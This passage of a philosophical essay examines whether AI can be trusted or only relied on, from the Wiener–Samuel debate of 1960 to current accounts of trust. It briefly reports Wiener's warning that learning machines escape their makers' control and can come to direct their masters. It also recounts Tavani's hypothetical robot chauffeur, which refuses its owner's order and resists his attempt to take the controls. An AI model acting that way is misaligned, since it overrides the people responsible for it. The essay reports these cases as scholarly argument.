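# Whether software can be trusted without agency, and whether AI differs from ordinary software

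## What is claimed when people say AI is just software

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on computers, as spreadsheets and payroll systems do. People who call it "just software" or "just a computer program" are usually trying to settle whether it is dangerous or whether anyone should trust it, but they disagree on the answer. The dispute goes back at least to 1960, when two men who knew the early learning programs argued about them in the journal *Science*.

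In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in May 1960, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that machines which learn may develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". He was arguing against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it, and against the conclusion people often drew from it, that we can always step in and control what we have made. He conceded that people can probably work out eventually how any machine they make behaves. But a machine works far faster than its makers, so they may understand what it did only after it has finished, and someone who doesn't know what is going on has no reason to turn it off. A bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum output can ruin its owner with unsaleable stock months before he notices. A machine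 that learned its strategy from war games could win by the rules of the game at the expense of the country's survival, if those rules differ from what the country wants.

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a program that learned to play checkers, replied in September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denies that a machine is a genie or has a will, and he restates the belief Wiener had attacked, that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from occasional malfunctions. He says any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by the programmer's rules. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he argues, must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

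Ada Lovelace had already expressed this thought in 1843. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could not originate anything and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints her note.

Most of Wiener's argument does not depend on machines having wills. The bottle factory can ruin its owner without wanting to. Eight years earlier, Wiener had said that the danger was no independent will, only "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel (1981) quoted that sentence with approval, in comments that otherwise accuse the later Wiener of an almost paranoid obsession with automation. When asked in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, Wiener said that the danger was real and that it was essentially intellectual laziness,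 a human failing. The 1960 article goes further in one passage, where Wiener compares an intelligent machine to a clever slave who ends up directing his master, and says that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

Wiener and Samuel both tied human control of a machine to human understanding of it. Their main disagreement was over whether a machine's performance could outpace that understanding. Wiener thought it could, and that a learning program was already a small case of this. Samuel thought it could not, because nobody can instruct a machine in something without first understanding how it is done. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for *Fortune*, Burck (1964) reported Samuel's view that machines would one day rewrite their own rules and design other machines, but only after people had shown them how to proceed, so people would stay in control.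 Understanding how two informed people could disagree about this while looking at the same checkers program requires knowing what the program contained.

### Programs, specifications and weights

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. A three-line program might take a price, multiply it by 1.2 and print the result. Real programs are much longer, but in *conventional software* the instructions that set the program's behaviour are still ones that people wrote, or could read, in a programming language.

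The readable text of a program is its *source code*. Computers run on numbers, and in the early days programmers wrote the numbers themselves. Samuel (1983), in *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, recalled writing his first checkers program directly in octal (base-eight digits) for a computer that did not yet exist. Later he could use an assembly language, in which a line might read ADD PRICE, TAX instead of a string of digits, but he had to write another program to turn his old digits into symbols. The same method let IBM maintain and improve its library of older programs. Source code is largely for this kind of work, because it lets a person find the line responsible for some behaviour and change it.

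A *specification* states in advance what a system must do for each kind of input. For a program that referees checkers, it might include the rule that a player who can capture must do so. Anyone can check the referee against that rule. A specification for *playing well* would have to give a sound reply to every position. One can be written for tic-tac-toe, but as Wiener pointed out, checkers had no such complete theory in 1960. Burck put the number of possible choices in a game at 10 to the power of 40, too many for any computer to run through. Samuel could define winning, but he could not say in advance which move was right in each position.

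So he had the program estimate. The method, as Wiener describes it, is to score each position that a move would lead to by a few factors, such as the value of pieces gained or lost and their mobility, and to give each factor a number that sets how much it counts. Those numbers are *weights*. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the program uses two factors:

score = 3 × (lead in pieces) + 1 × (moves available)

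One move would leave the program a piece ahead with 2 moves available, which scores 3 + 2 = 5. Another would leave it level in pieces with 6 moves available, which scores 6, so the program makes that move.

*Training* is the automatic adjustment of weights on data. Here the data are records of past games, and a learning routine searches for the weights that best separate won games from lost ones. Suppose it raises the first weight from 3 to 5 because a lead in pieces mattered more than the old weight reflected. The two moves now score 7 and 6, so the program chooses the other one, although nobody has edited the source code. Samuel's program had one routine of this kind and another that stored past positions and how they had turned out. According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours of play, checkers machines became markedly better than the people who had programmed them.

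This is why both men could feel that the program supported their views. Samuel had put in the rules of the game and the procedure for learning, and everything the program did followed from those and from the games it played. In that sense, it produced only what had been put in. But Samuel had not chosen the final weights and could not have predicted them. If "put in" means "had in mind", the program produced a good deal that nobody had put in, and Wiener concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. Samuel drew a more modest conclusion from his own defeats, telling Burck that the program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years.

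In 1959, Samuel expected learning to "eliminate the need for much of this detailed programming effort" (quoted in segyges, *AI history in quotes*). Learning has replaced much of that effort in most of what people now call AI. A *trained model* is a large set of weights, adjusted automatically on data, that turns inputs into outputs, such as a photograph into the word "cat" or a question into a paragraph. A language model has billions of weights, compared with the short list of factors in a checkers program, and people did not choose a factor for each weight to represent.

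In the industry's usage, an *AI agent* is a trained model that is given tools and carries out tasks in many steps. For example, if someone asks for a train ticket to Leeds on Friday, the model first outputs a request to search a timetable. A conventional program runs the search and feeds the results back to the model, which then outputs a request to buy a seat on a particular train. The loop continues until the ticket arrives. "Agent" here is a product name, and it does not settle whether the system has agency.

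### Four claims

With the computing terms in place, "it's just software" turns out to serve at least four claims, and people slide between them:

- Software is harmless, because it has no will.
- Software cannot be trusted, because it has no will.
- Trust and distrust do not apply to software at all.
- AI is no longer software in the sense that matters.

Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", which is close to claiming that AI is harmless. Wiener's article is closer to the claim that the old assumptions about machines no longer apply, although he was writing about control and foresight and said little about trust.

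Three more words need working definitions. *Reliance* is acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform, whatever its reasons, as when someone relies on a shelf to hold books. *Trust* is reliance plus something more, and philosophers disagree about what that is and whether only agents can be trusted. *Agency* is the capacity to act for goals or reasons, and stronger senses add commitment, feeling or moral responsibility. Samuel's "will" falls somewhere in that range, though it is hard to say where. Burck describes him scoffing at the idea that machines will gain a will "properly defined", but does not give the definition at that point.

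The premise that software has no will can seem too obvious to defend, partly because the ordinary meaning of "machine" includes it. The *Oxford English Dictionary* definition discussed in *Can Machines Think* contrasts a machine with a being that has life, consciousness and will. On that usage, "it is only a machine" and "it has no will" mean nearly the same thing. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built early problem-solving programs, were among those working on AI in the 1960s who did not accept the contrast. They argued that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer, since genes program us at birth and experience programs us after that. Samuel had presented a similar option as absurd.

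Even if everyone agrees that AI is just software, that does not settle how it should be used. Two doctors could agree entirely about what a program lacks and still disagree about whether it should set drug doses on their ward. One might say there is no harm in letting it because it has no designs on anybody, while the other might say they must not let it because it does not care whether the patient lives.

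Each doctor has added something without saying so. The first assumes that the harm worth fearing comes from bad intentions, or that the staff will catch any other kind in time. The second assumes that one should hand a patient's safety only to something that cares about the outcome or can answer for it. Neither assumption is about computers. One concerns where harm comes from, the other what trust requires, and a closer look at the program's source code would not decide between them. (Strictly speaking the two conclusions can both be true, since a thing might be harmless and still not be something one trusts. It is as advice that they collide.)

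### Two readings of "cannot be trusted"

Another problem with the second doctor's view is that "cannot be trusted" has two meanings. Something is a *candidate for trust* if people can correctly describe it as trusted or distrusted, whether or not it deserves trust. A colleague who has lied twice about money is a candidate, but he is *untrustworthy*, meaning he does not deserve trust. The number seven is not a candidate, so nobody can trust it, but it would be silly to warn people against it for that reason.

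If the doctor means that trust and distrust do not apply to software, then the remark contains no warning, because it does not imply that the program is untrustworthy. The ward may still have excellent grounds to rely on the program, as it relies on the lifts. A doctor who wants to keep the program away from patients needs an argument about its reliability.

If the doctor means that the program can be judged on trustworthiness and does not deserve trust, the remark is a real warning, but it contradicts the claim that trust and distrust do not apply. It also leaves unexplained what a program that deserved trust could be like. An untrustworthy colleague could have been honest, but if lacking a will makes this program undeserving, then every program is undeserving, however well tested. A warning based on something else, such as a record of wrong doses, avoids this problem, but it does not depend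 on the program's lack of a will.

People easily confuse the two readings in conversation. A speaker argues that software is not the kind of thing one trusts, which sounds like a point about the meaning of "trust", and then concludes that people should be wary of software, which is a point about risk.

### What "no longer software" could mean

An AI system is software in the plain sense that its weights are numbers in a file, and a conventional program reads the file and does the arithmetic. People who say AI is no longer software must therefore be using the word in a narrower sense, and there are two likely candidates.

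One is that the premise about the will has become false: trained models, or the AI agents that companies build from them, now have agency in some sense strong enough to matter. Samuel allowed for roughly this exception. He told Burck that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, and that it might act independently of them. But he thought this was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night, because nobody knew enough about how the brain is wired to copy it. He added that people's control over such a machine would grow only as far as their understanding of it did.

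The other is that people no longer write the instructions that determine the behaviour, so knowing what they put in tells them much less about what will come out. Someone can accept this and still agree with Samuel that no machine wants anything. It most directly affects the claim that the machine is harmless, at least where that claim depends on the makers knowing what the machine will do and being able to stop it. It matters less to whether trust applies to software. If trust applies only to beings with motives, it doesn't apply to a machine without them, whether a programmer wrote its instructions or a training procedure set its weights.

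## The argument that only an agent can be trusted

Theories that reserve trust for beings with motives, commitments or responsibility are *agent-centred accounts*. Most of the philosophers who deny that anyone can trust AI start from an account of this kind, and their argument has four steps:

1. Trusting someone means relying on them, plus something more.
2. The something more makes sense only when it is directed at an agent.
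3. AI systems are not agents in the relevant sense.
4. So people can rely on AI systems, but they cannot trust them.

The conclusion follows only if "agent" means the same thing throughout the argument. What counts as an agent here depends on what trust adds to reliance.

### What trust adds to reliance

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) proposes that trusting people means relying on their good will towards you. Someone who trusts gives another person the chance to do harm and expects them not to take it. Relying on a person's habits, fear or greed is not trust, although the two often occur together. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier wrote, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on a routine that had nothing to do with them. Customers who have heard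 about poisoned food in the shops may rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful, and also trust him to want them unharmed.

Karen Jones refined this proposal in 1996. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, one problem she addressed is that people sometimes object to being trusted. Nobody minds being thought kind, so they must be objecting to being counted on. Jones therefore added that a trusted person should be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. She later abandoned the goodwill theory, because goodwill covers too little if it means friendly feeling and nearly everything if it means any decent motive. On her newer view, a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone depends on her as a reason to act. She may act from love, duty or conscientiousness, but not from indifference or ill will.

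In Richard Holton's 1994 account, to trust people is to treat them as responsible for what they do and to be ready to feel betrayed if they fail. Alberto Giubilini, writing on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, retells Holton's example of a rock climber who can either grab a rope or take a companion's hand. Both may be equally likely to hold. The climber will feel let down if the companion doesn't bother to pull, but won't feel betrayed if the rope fails.

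Katherine Hawley thought this still let in too much. Her partner might rely on her to cook dinner every night, and treat her as a responsible person, without trusting her to do it, because he knows she has never agreed to make dinner a matter of trust. In her 2014 account, trusting people to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. The commitment can come from a promise or a role, and the person may not welcome it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of someone who reliably brings too much lunch to work. A colleague might count on the leftovers, but that would be reliance rather than trust, because the person has no commitment to provide them.

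These proposals give the same answer about Kant's neighbours, since Kant had no commitment to keep time for them, but different answers about another standard case, which Nancy Potter devised and an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* recounts. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. His conduct is predictable, but many philosophers deny that he is trustworthy. On Baier's theory, he isn't, because the women are relying on his fear. Hawley, however, held that a person can be trustworthy in a specific respect by acting in line with a commitment, whatever the motive. If the employer has a commitment to treat his staff fairly, as his role suggests, he seems to be trustworthy in that respect. Margaret Urban Walker, who ties trust to what we think people ought to do, explicitly allows fear of penalties as a trustworthy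 person's motive. So only readers who already thought motives matter have good reason to treat the case as evidence that they do.

Meaning well may not be enough for trust either. A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who cares about the women who work for him but keeps hard tasks from them because he believes stereotypes about their intelligence. The women may see that he means well and still not trust him.

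### Ryan's five components

The argument reached AI policy through the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in 2019. Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) reports that the group knew people don't typically call machines trustworthy but wanted to extend the word to AI anyway. The group applied it to the technology itself, the organisations behind it and the social and technical systems around it. Ryan doesn't object to trusting the organisations, but he disputes the claim that the technology itself can be trustworthy.

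Ryan divides theories of trust into three accounts. On the *rational* account, trusting someone means predicting what they will do. The *affective* account, which he takes from Baier and from Jones's 1996 paper, adds an expectation of goodwill. The *normative* account concerns what the trusted person ought to do, and it requires someone whom others can properly blame. He then breaks a person A's trust in B to do X into five components and asks which of them AI can meet.

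| Component | Rational | Affective | Normative | Can AI meet it, according to Ryan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has confidence that B will do X | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A believes B is competent to do X | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A is vulnerable to what B does | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A may feel betrayed if B fails | Not required | Yes | Yes | No |
| B has the right motive | Any motive will do | Goodwill towards A | Commitment to the relationship with A | No |

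AI meets only the rational account of trust. Of the three components it meets, confidence and vulnerability are facts about the person using it, and a rope can meet them too. The third, competence, concerns the system, but Ryan treats it as an engineering problem that better technology can solve, as it did in chess.

To show that betrayal does not apply, Ryan says that people may be disappointed by a computer that won't start, a lift that is out of order or a dog that tears up the couch while its owner is at work, but would not normally feel betrayed. He then cites the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, so he orders the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and resists when he tries to take the controls. Tavani says that he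 would feel let down, but that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its code left it unable to do anything else. Ryan agrees, and adds that only full moral agents can betray anyone.

The motive component excludes AI for different reasons on the two remaining accounts. Goodwill, as Ryan defines it, requires the ability to feel something about the person relying on you, and he holds that AI feels nothing. The normative account requires the ability to answer for what you do. Some writers say that nobody is responsible for what learning machines do, because their makers no longer control them. Ryan replies that a company is still responsible for its product when the product does something the company didn't expect.

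This leaves the rational account, where Ryan has to argue that meeting the account's conditions doesn't show that something can be trusted. He says the account describes reliance but calls it trust. He cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's observation that competent people with the same evidence should reach similar judgements about whether someone is reliable, but we don't expect them to agree about whether to trust him. People also trust those with poor records, as they do when they make peace with an enemy who has broken agreements before. This shows that people's trust doesn't always match their predictions, but it is less clear that prediction is never enough for trust. For that claim, Ryan relies on the case of Potter's employer, which Hawley's account would treat differently.

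### Accountability in place of trust

Joanna Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance: No One Should Trust AI*, a short essay for the United Nations University, gives two arguments, one of which is about the meaning of "trust". She defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one party believes the other's promises. AI, she says, is a set of software development techniques whose only peers are other such techniques, and those don't trust anything. The weak point is the word "peers". Patients trust surgeons and small children trust their parents, and it is hard to define "peers" to include them without already assuming the argument's conclusion.

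Her other argument is more practical, and it would hold even if she were wrong about the meaning of "trust". Nobody should *need* to trust an AI system, because engineers can build it for accountability. Developers can log what code they wrote, when and why, and which data and software libraries they used. They can document their tests before release and monitor the system afterwards. People can then know how likely the system is to perform its task, "and only that task", and can hold the humans behind it to account when it causes damage.

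Many people object that machine learning makes this impossible. Bryson answers that the people who work in banks and governments also learn and act on their own, and that their brains are more inscrutable than anything engineers have built. Yet we have held these institutions accountable for centuries by keeping records of who did what. She also wrote that, as of 2018, the world had learned within a week of every death involving a driverless car what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did.

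The comparison with banks supports part of what she wants. An investigator needs good records to assign blame after the event, but doesn't need to understand the trader's brain. But no one can tell from a bank's records what the trader will do tomorrow, and knowing that a system will perform its task and nothing else requires that kind of prediction. This takes tests that resemble the conditions of use and a statement of what counts as performing the task. Samuel could not supply such a statement even for good play at checkers.

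Accountability does not remove the need for trust either. A patient will not read the logs, so she has to trust whoever does. Bryson seems to accept this, since she ends by saying that AI should help increase the trustworthiness of "our institutions and ourselves".

In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Joshua Hatherley (2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He compares two cases. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave home at 9am every Monday for a month and relies on her to do so again. Brendan, who has been in pain for years, relies on the doctor who has treated him for 15 years and is confident that she can help. Both men rely on someone, but it seems wrong to say that Stan trusts Jane. Hatherley considers two explanations for the difference, and both rule out trust in AI. If trust requires a motive such as goodwill, AI has no motives. If trust creates an obligation,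 AI cannot bear one. When a system misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, people look to blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Hatherley concludes that saying one trusts an AI is like saying one trusts the sun to rise.

He also quotes the political theorist Russell Hardin, who takes trust to mean believing that another person takes my interests into account because they are mine. Hardin said he would not, in the usual sense, trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to discover his interests and try to serve them, although he might rely on it heavily. The automaton is a harder case than the sun because it does respond to his interests. Hardin's reason for excluding it must be that it doesn't do so deliberately, or for his sake.

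Hatherley's practical worry is that patients could come to depend on the judgement of AI, which they cannot trust. While AI is a tool like a stethoscope, patients still trust the doctor who interprets it. But if AI becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors will be obliged to defer to it. He notes that there was little evidence on accuracy when he wrote. A review had found AI matching clinicians at certain diagnostic tasks, but only 14 of the 31,587 articles its search returned compared the two on the same test data.

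Even if AI surpasses doctors, the loss of trust may be smaller than Hatherley fears. A doctor who defers to AI still chooses which system to use, and she can notice when a patient is unlike the cases it handles well. Patients can trust her to do that work conscientiously. They might also trust the hospital, but Hatherley sets trust in institutions aside to concentrate on trust between people.

Both Ryan and Hatherley want the European Union to speak of "reliable AI". Hatherley calls the pursuit of trustworthy AI valuable but conceptually mistaken, and he reports that Thomas Metzinger, a key member of the expert group, had suggested the same in 2019. The two sides do not differ much in practice. Ryan approvingly quotes the guidelines' requirement for mechanisms to ensure responsibility and accountability. If the group used "trustworthy AI" as a label for reliable systems with people accountable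 for them, the critics' proposal would change the label more than the requirements. Ryan believes the label does harm, because it leads people to credit machines with feelings and helps companies avoid blame. These are claims about how people react to a word, but he supports them with conceptual argument and no measurements.

### Hospitals and dogs

People say they trust the courts, their bank or their dog. None of these is a person, so if people mean this literally, something can be trusted without being a person.

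Philosophers disagree about whether institutions can be trusted. *Public Trust* (2013) holds that people can trust, distrust or merely rely on them, much as they do individuals. Hawley was sceptical. Her main reason, according to Matthew Bennett's *Trusting groups* (2023), was that the distinction between trust and reliance does not carry over to groups. Ryan leaves open whether an organisation can have commitments of its own or whether trust in it is really trust in the many people who make it up.

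If trusting a hospital means trusting its staff, the hospital is no counterexample, because the trust is still in people. If people can trust the hospital itself, then they can trust something that has no feelings of its own, which would weaken the affective version of the argument. This would do little to show that AI can be trusted, because a hospital has people who understand what an obligation is, and through them it can accept obligations and answer for failing to meet them.

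Jeff Buechner and Tavani argue that people can trust a whole network of humans and artificial agents, such as eBay, where a buyer deals with a website, its algorithms and its staff all at once. Ryan replies that the buyer trusts the company and relies on the algorithms. In another of their examples, a passenger who gets poor service may resent the airline without resenting any particular employee. Ryan argues that if trust in the airline doesn't extend to each employee, there is no reason to think it extends to each piece of software.

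Writers who agree about AI disagree about dogs. Ryan puts the dog that tore up the couch in the same list as the lift. Giubilini thinks people trust pets only to the extent that they imagine them as human. Pepijn Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, says a dog can be trustworthy if it responds to the trust its owner puts in it. Al applies the same test to hospitals, so one whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy even if its care were perfect.

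A dog seems to feel affection for its owner but nobody holds it morally responsible, while a hospital has responsibilities but no affection. If both can literally be trusted, then trust doesn't always require feeling, and it doesn't always require moral responsibility either. A looser version of the argument is still possible, in which trust requires at least one of the two and AI has neither. The claim about AI then needs more support, because it must rule out every capacity that might be enough for trust.

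### What the argument assumes about machines

Ryan limits his paper to *narrow AI*, meaning systems that people design and use for specific or limited tasks, because the expert group had the same focus and because he considered general AI, with the broad cognitive abilities of a human, to be speculative. A language model that drafts contracts, writes programs and answers medical questions fits this definition of narrow AI poorly. That doesn't make it general AI in Ryan's sense, or mean that it feels anything. But a reader would need to check whether his reasons still hold for such a model before applying his conclusion to it.

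One of Ryan's reasons is that AI gives "a pre-defined and programmed response" when it imitates an emotional reaction, and that artificial agents act on criteria or rules their developers supplied. This is true of much conventional software but not of trained models, whose responses nobody writes in advance. Ryan partly concedes this when, discussing responsibility, he says that AI's decisions often surprise its creators. A response that nobody wrote can still have no feeling behind it, so this objection doesn't show that anyone can trust AI. But Ryan needs some other reason to say that AI lacks feeling than that programmers determined its responses.

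Tavani's remark that Johnny-Bot could not have done otherwise has a similar problem. Newell and Simon argued in the 1960s that genes and experience program people too. If prior causes were enough to excuse the robot, they would also excuse a human chauffeur. The difference must lie in what the human can do, perhaps recognise an emergency as a reason to break a rule. Whether a given machine has an ability like that is partly a question about the machine, so we can't answer it from the meaning of "trust".

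Al's argument is partly empirical. Following Jones's later work, he says that trust functions to give the trusted person an extra reason to come through, as when someone tells a friend "I'm counting on you". Relying on a car doesn't make it less likely to break down. "Current AI systems are like cars in this respect", he writes. YouTube will not recommend better videos because someone trusts it, and blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn won't improve the next route.

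Those examples are convincing, but they don't settle the matter for language models. A language model's output depends on the words people put into it, so telling it that someone is depending on the answer can change the answer. Al's simplest version of the claim, that trusting a system doesn't change how it acts, is therefore too broad for language models. But Jones requires more than a response, because the trusted party must treat the other person's dependence as a reason. A lift door with a sensor responds when someone steps into the gap, but nobody thinks it does so out of consideration. The version of the claim that matters for trust is harder to test, because it depends on why the output changes, which is part of the question of whether AI systems have goals or reasons at all.

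A more recent defence is meant to hold regardless of the current state of the technology. *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational for Human Agents Not to Trust Artificial Agents* (2025) claims that programmers cannot, even in principle, give an artificial agent a self, and that it therefore cannot properly understand the words "I" and "me". Someone can know that the holder of a certain lottery ticket has won without realising that the ticket is his own. According to the article, an artificial agent is always in a similar position. It can understand that a certain agent, described from the outside, has been entrusted with a task, but it cannot know that *it* is that agent. So it cannot know that anyone is trusting it, or understand what it would mean for it to be responsible.

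If this is right, better performance will never make a difference, and Ryan's restriction to narrow AI is unnecessary. But the premise is much more contestable. Suppose a household robot hears "you are responsible for locking the door tonight" and locks the door, while the robot next to it does nothing. The first robot has at least behaved as though it knew which of them the sentence was about. The article's argument works only if this falls short of understanding, and anyone who thinks that understanding "I" consists in being able to do such things will reject the premise.

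The article also argues that a record of good performance is not enough for trust. Jack has done a task for Jill every time she asked, but perhaps only because he felt like it, and he may change his mind. The article says that the same worry arises if Jack and Jill are both digital agents, but this is not obvious, because a program without wishes cannot change its mind in this way. It can still fail when its inputs change, which is a reason to ask how far its record applies to new conditions, as we would ask about an ordinary object such as a rope.

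The article's conclusion is weaker than Ryan's in one way. The article uses the Buechner–Tavani model, which lets artificial agents take part in trust relations, and argues that it is rational not to trust them in several kinds of circumstance. Ryan rejects the model and says that nobody can ever trust AI.

### From "cannot be trusted" to "untrustworthy"

Ryan doesn't take a fifth step, from "AI cannot be trusted" to "AI is untrustworthy", which would confuse the two readings of the first phrase. He says his conclusion doesn't mean we should distrust AI, and quotes Jones's remark that various forms of "relying on and taking for granted" lie between trust and distrust. Giubilini also distinguishes the two readings, and says that if AI is only a tool, we can neither trust nor distrust it.

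Hawley's theory of distrust shows why the extra step fails. On her account, distrusting people means believing that they have a commitment to do something but not relying on them to meet it. Someone might decide not to rely on a busy colleague without distrusting him. If an AI system has no commitments, then declining to use it is like declining to use a frayed rope. Calling the rope untrustworthy would add nothing to calling it frayed. Calling a person untrustworthy normally does add something. Jason D'Cruz writes in *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy* (2020) that it impugns their moral character, while noticing that someone can't be relied on to be gregarious is no insult.

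D'Cruz criticizes Hawley's definition with the example of a financier who buys insurance that pays out if borrowers default. The financier believes that the borrowers have a commitment to repay and isn't relying on them to do it, yet it seems wrong to say he distrusts them. This objection is that her definition counts too many cases as distrust, so it doesn't support extending distrust to machines. D'Cruz's own account also confines distrust to situations in which we think someone ought to do something. On a goodwill theory, distrust would be an expectation of ill will, which a thing without a will can't have. On each of these theories, whatever rules out trusting AI also rules out distrusting it. A few philosophers hold that we distrust whatever we don't trust, but unless they limit this to beings that someone could trust, their view implies that we distrust numbers.

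Some of the wording in this literature can still lead readers into the mistake. Ryan says that any trust people place in AI is "misplaced trust", a phrase he takes from O'Neill. In the passage he quotes, O'Neill is talking about deceivers who attract trust they don't deserve. Applied to AI, the phrase has to mean trust in something that cannot receive it, but a reader could easily think that AI had been found doing something wrong. Bryson's subtitle, "No One Should Trust AI", can be misread in the same way. It sounds like a warning about a bad character, but her essay argues for logging, testing and holding manufacturers to account.

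If the argument's premises are true, it supports a limited warning that someone who trusts a thing that cannot be trusted has a false belief about why it will perform. A frightened patient might think a triage program will take extra care with her because she has told it how worried she is, so she might not call the clinic a second time. Her mistake would be dangerous even if the program were very accurate, because she is relying on extra care that it doesn't take. The remedy is to tell her what the program does with what she tells it and how often it misses cases like hers.

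## Accounts of trust that include things without agency

According to a *non-agential account* of trust, people can trust some things that have no motives, commitments or responsibility. Its defenders usually accept the first step of the argument against trusting AI, that trust is reliance plus something more. They reject the second step because they think people can direct this extra element at a rope, a knife or a program.

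These accounts are easiest to compare using a single case. Suppose a hospital uses a trained model to look for cancer in breast scans. A radiologist examines any scan the model marks as suspicious. Patients whose scans it marks as clear get a reassuring letter, usually without a doctor checking the scan. Nobody thinks the model wishes the patients well or has promised them anything.

### Relying without asking

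In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that climbers can trust their ropes, whereas Holton used a climber's rope to argue that people only rely on objects. A novice halfway up a wall already relies on the rope to save her life, but she keeps wondering whether it will hold, so she does not yet trust it. In one training method, climbers repeatedly jump off just above their last anchor point until falling bores them. An experienced climber thinks about the climb and does not wonder whether the rope will hold.

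On this account, trusting something to perform means having an attitude of not questioning that it will. The attitude combines a disposition to accept immediately that the thing will perform with a disposition to turn aside questions about that acceptance. Nguyen borrows this structure from Holton's work on willpower, in which someone who makes a resolution intends to do something and also intends not to let that intention be deflected. Strong enough evidence can still reopen the question. People need attitudes like this because they have limited attention and cannot check everything they depend on.

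Distrust is then an actively questioning attitude, and there is a neutral state between trust and distrust. Nguyen trusts pavements and distrusts icy ground. He is neutral about the average hiking path, where he walks without worrying but starts to pay attention if it gets bumpy.

A radiologist who releases the model's clear results without questioning them trusts it in this sense. A colleague who has no time to re-examine those scans but worries about each one relies on the model while distrusting it. Someone can know that the model makes mistakes and still trust it. Nguyen imagines a researcher who studies how unreliable memory is but never doubts her own memory of what she had for breakfast. Similarly, the first radiologist could publish papers on the model's error rate and still accept each result without question.

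His best evidence comes from a car accident in which another driver hit him head-on. Afterwards he relied on other drivers as much as before, and his opinion of their goodwill had not changed, but he could no longer stop worrying about them. He says that he had lost his trust. If so, trust can disappear while everything in Baier's theory of it stays the same. A defender of Baier could answer that he lost his ease but not his trust, and the example does not rule this out.

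Nguyen also has to explain betrayal, since he accepts Baier's view that it is a sign of trust. He points out that people feel betrayed by their own memory or hands, which have no goodwill to withdraw. He argues that we build such things into the way we think and act, and feel alienated from them when they stop working as parts of us. He uses this to explain why a collapsing bookshelf is only annoying, while a sudden failure of a car's steering produces a much sharper reaction. To critics who call this use of "betrayal" a metaphor, he replies that there must still be a reason why people use the word after an earthquake, when they have to rely on the ground as much as ever but cannot take it for granted.

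That reply shows that people can have an attitude towards objects that goes beyond reliance, but it does not show that this attitude is the same as their attitude towards a friend. Nguyen himself describes two species of trust and says that his account should not replace the agent-centred ones. A patient could therefore trust the cancer model in Nguyen's sense but not in Baier's.

Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, describes a related proposal by Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, who define "simple trust" as being willing to rely on something to achieve a goal, and planning to do so without deliberately gathering or processing more information about whether it can. The hospital has simple trust in its model if it plans to use the model without further audits. If the worried radiologist has decided not to check any further, she has simple trust but not Nguyen's unquestioning attitude,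 so the two accounts disagree about whether she trusts the model.

Both accounts face problems when applied to people. Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his walk, would count as trusting him once they stopped thinking about whether he would appear. This removes the contrast Baier meant the example to show. Emma Gordon argued in 2022 that people also sometimes seem to trust someone whose performance they are monitoring, which both accounts would rule out.

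Neither definition covers what makes a thing deserve trust. Under both, a hospital that has stopped auditing a bad model trusts it just as much as one that has stopped auditing a good model. Trust in medicine should therefore be limited. A new scanner or a different group of patients could make a once-accurate model miss more cancers, so someone has to keep checking for that. An individual radiologist can reasonably stop questioning the model's result on each scan if she knows that others in the hospital are still checking the model.

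### Discretion, with the blame for the designer

Philip Nickel's account, developed for medical AI, keeps more of the moral content of trust. As Viehoff reports it, to trust something is to give it discretion over a matter of value and to expect both that it will serve its purpose and that it ought to. In our example, the hospital gives the model a lot of discretion, because a clear result normally determines what happens to the patient. The hospital would give it very little if the model only highlighted areas for a radiologist who studied every scan anyway.

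On this account, patients who let the model make that decision can literally trust it. If the model misses an obvious tumour, it fails to do what it ought to do, but its designer is to blame. Nickel thus avoids one of Ryan's main objections to speaking of trust in AI, that doing so means holding a machine morally responsible.

Viehoff thinks this division is unstable. If a patient's feelings of betrayal are properly directed at the designer, an agent-centred theorist will say that the patient's trust was in the designer too.

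Sanford Goldberg makes a similar claim, that people who feel betrayed by a product are really holding its makers to account. Nguyen replies that a climber deciding whether to use an old rope needs to know what has happened to that rope, not what its manufacturer intended. Similarly, the hospital's model may have been built by honest and competent designers and still no longer suit the scanners the hospital uses. Asking about the model is therefore different from asking about its makers. An agent-centred theorist can accept this, though, and say that the question about the model is one of reliability.

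### Obligations that come from functions

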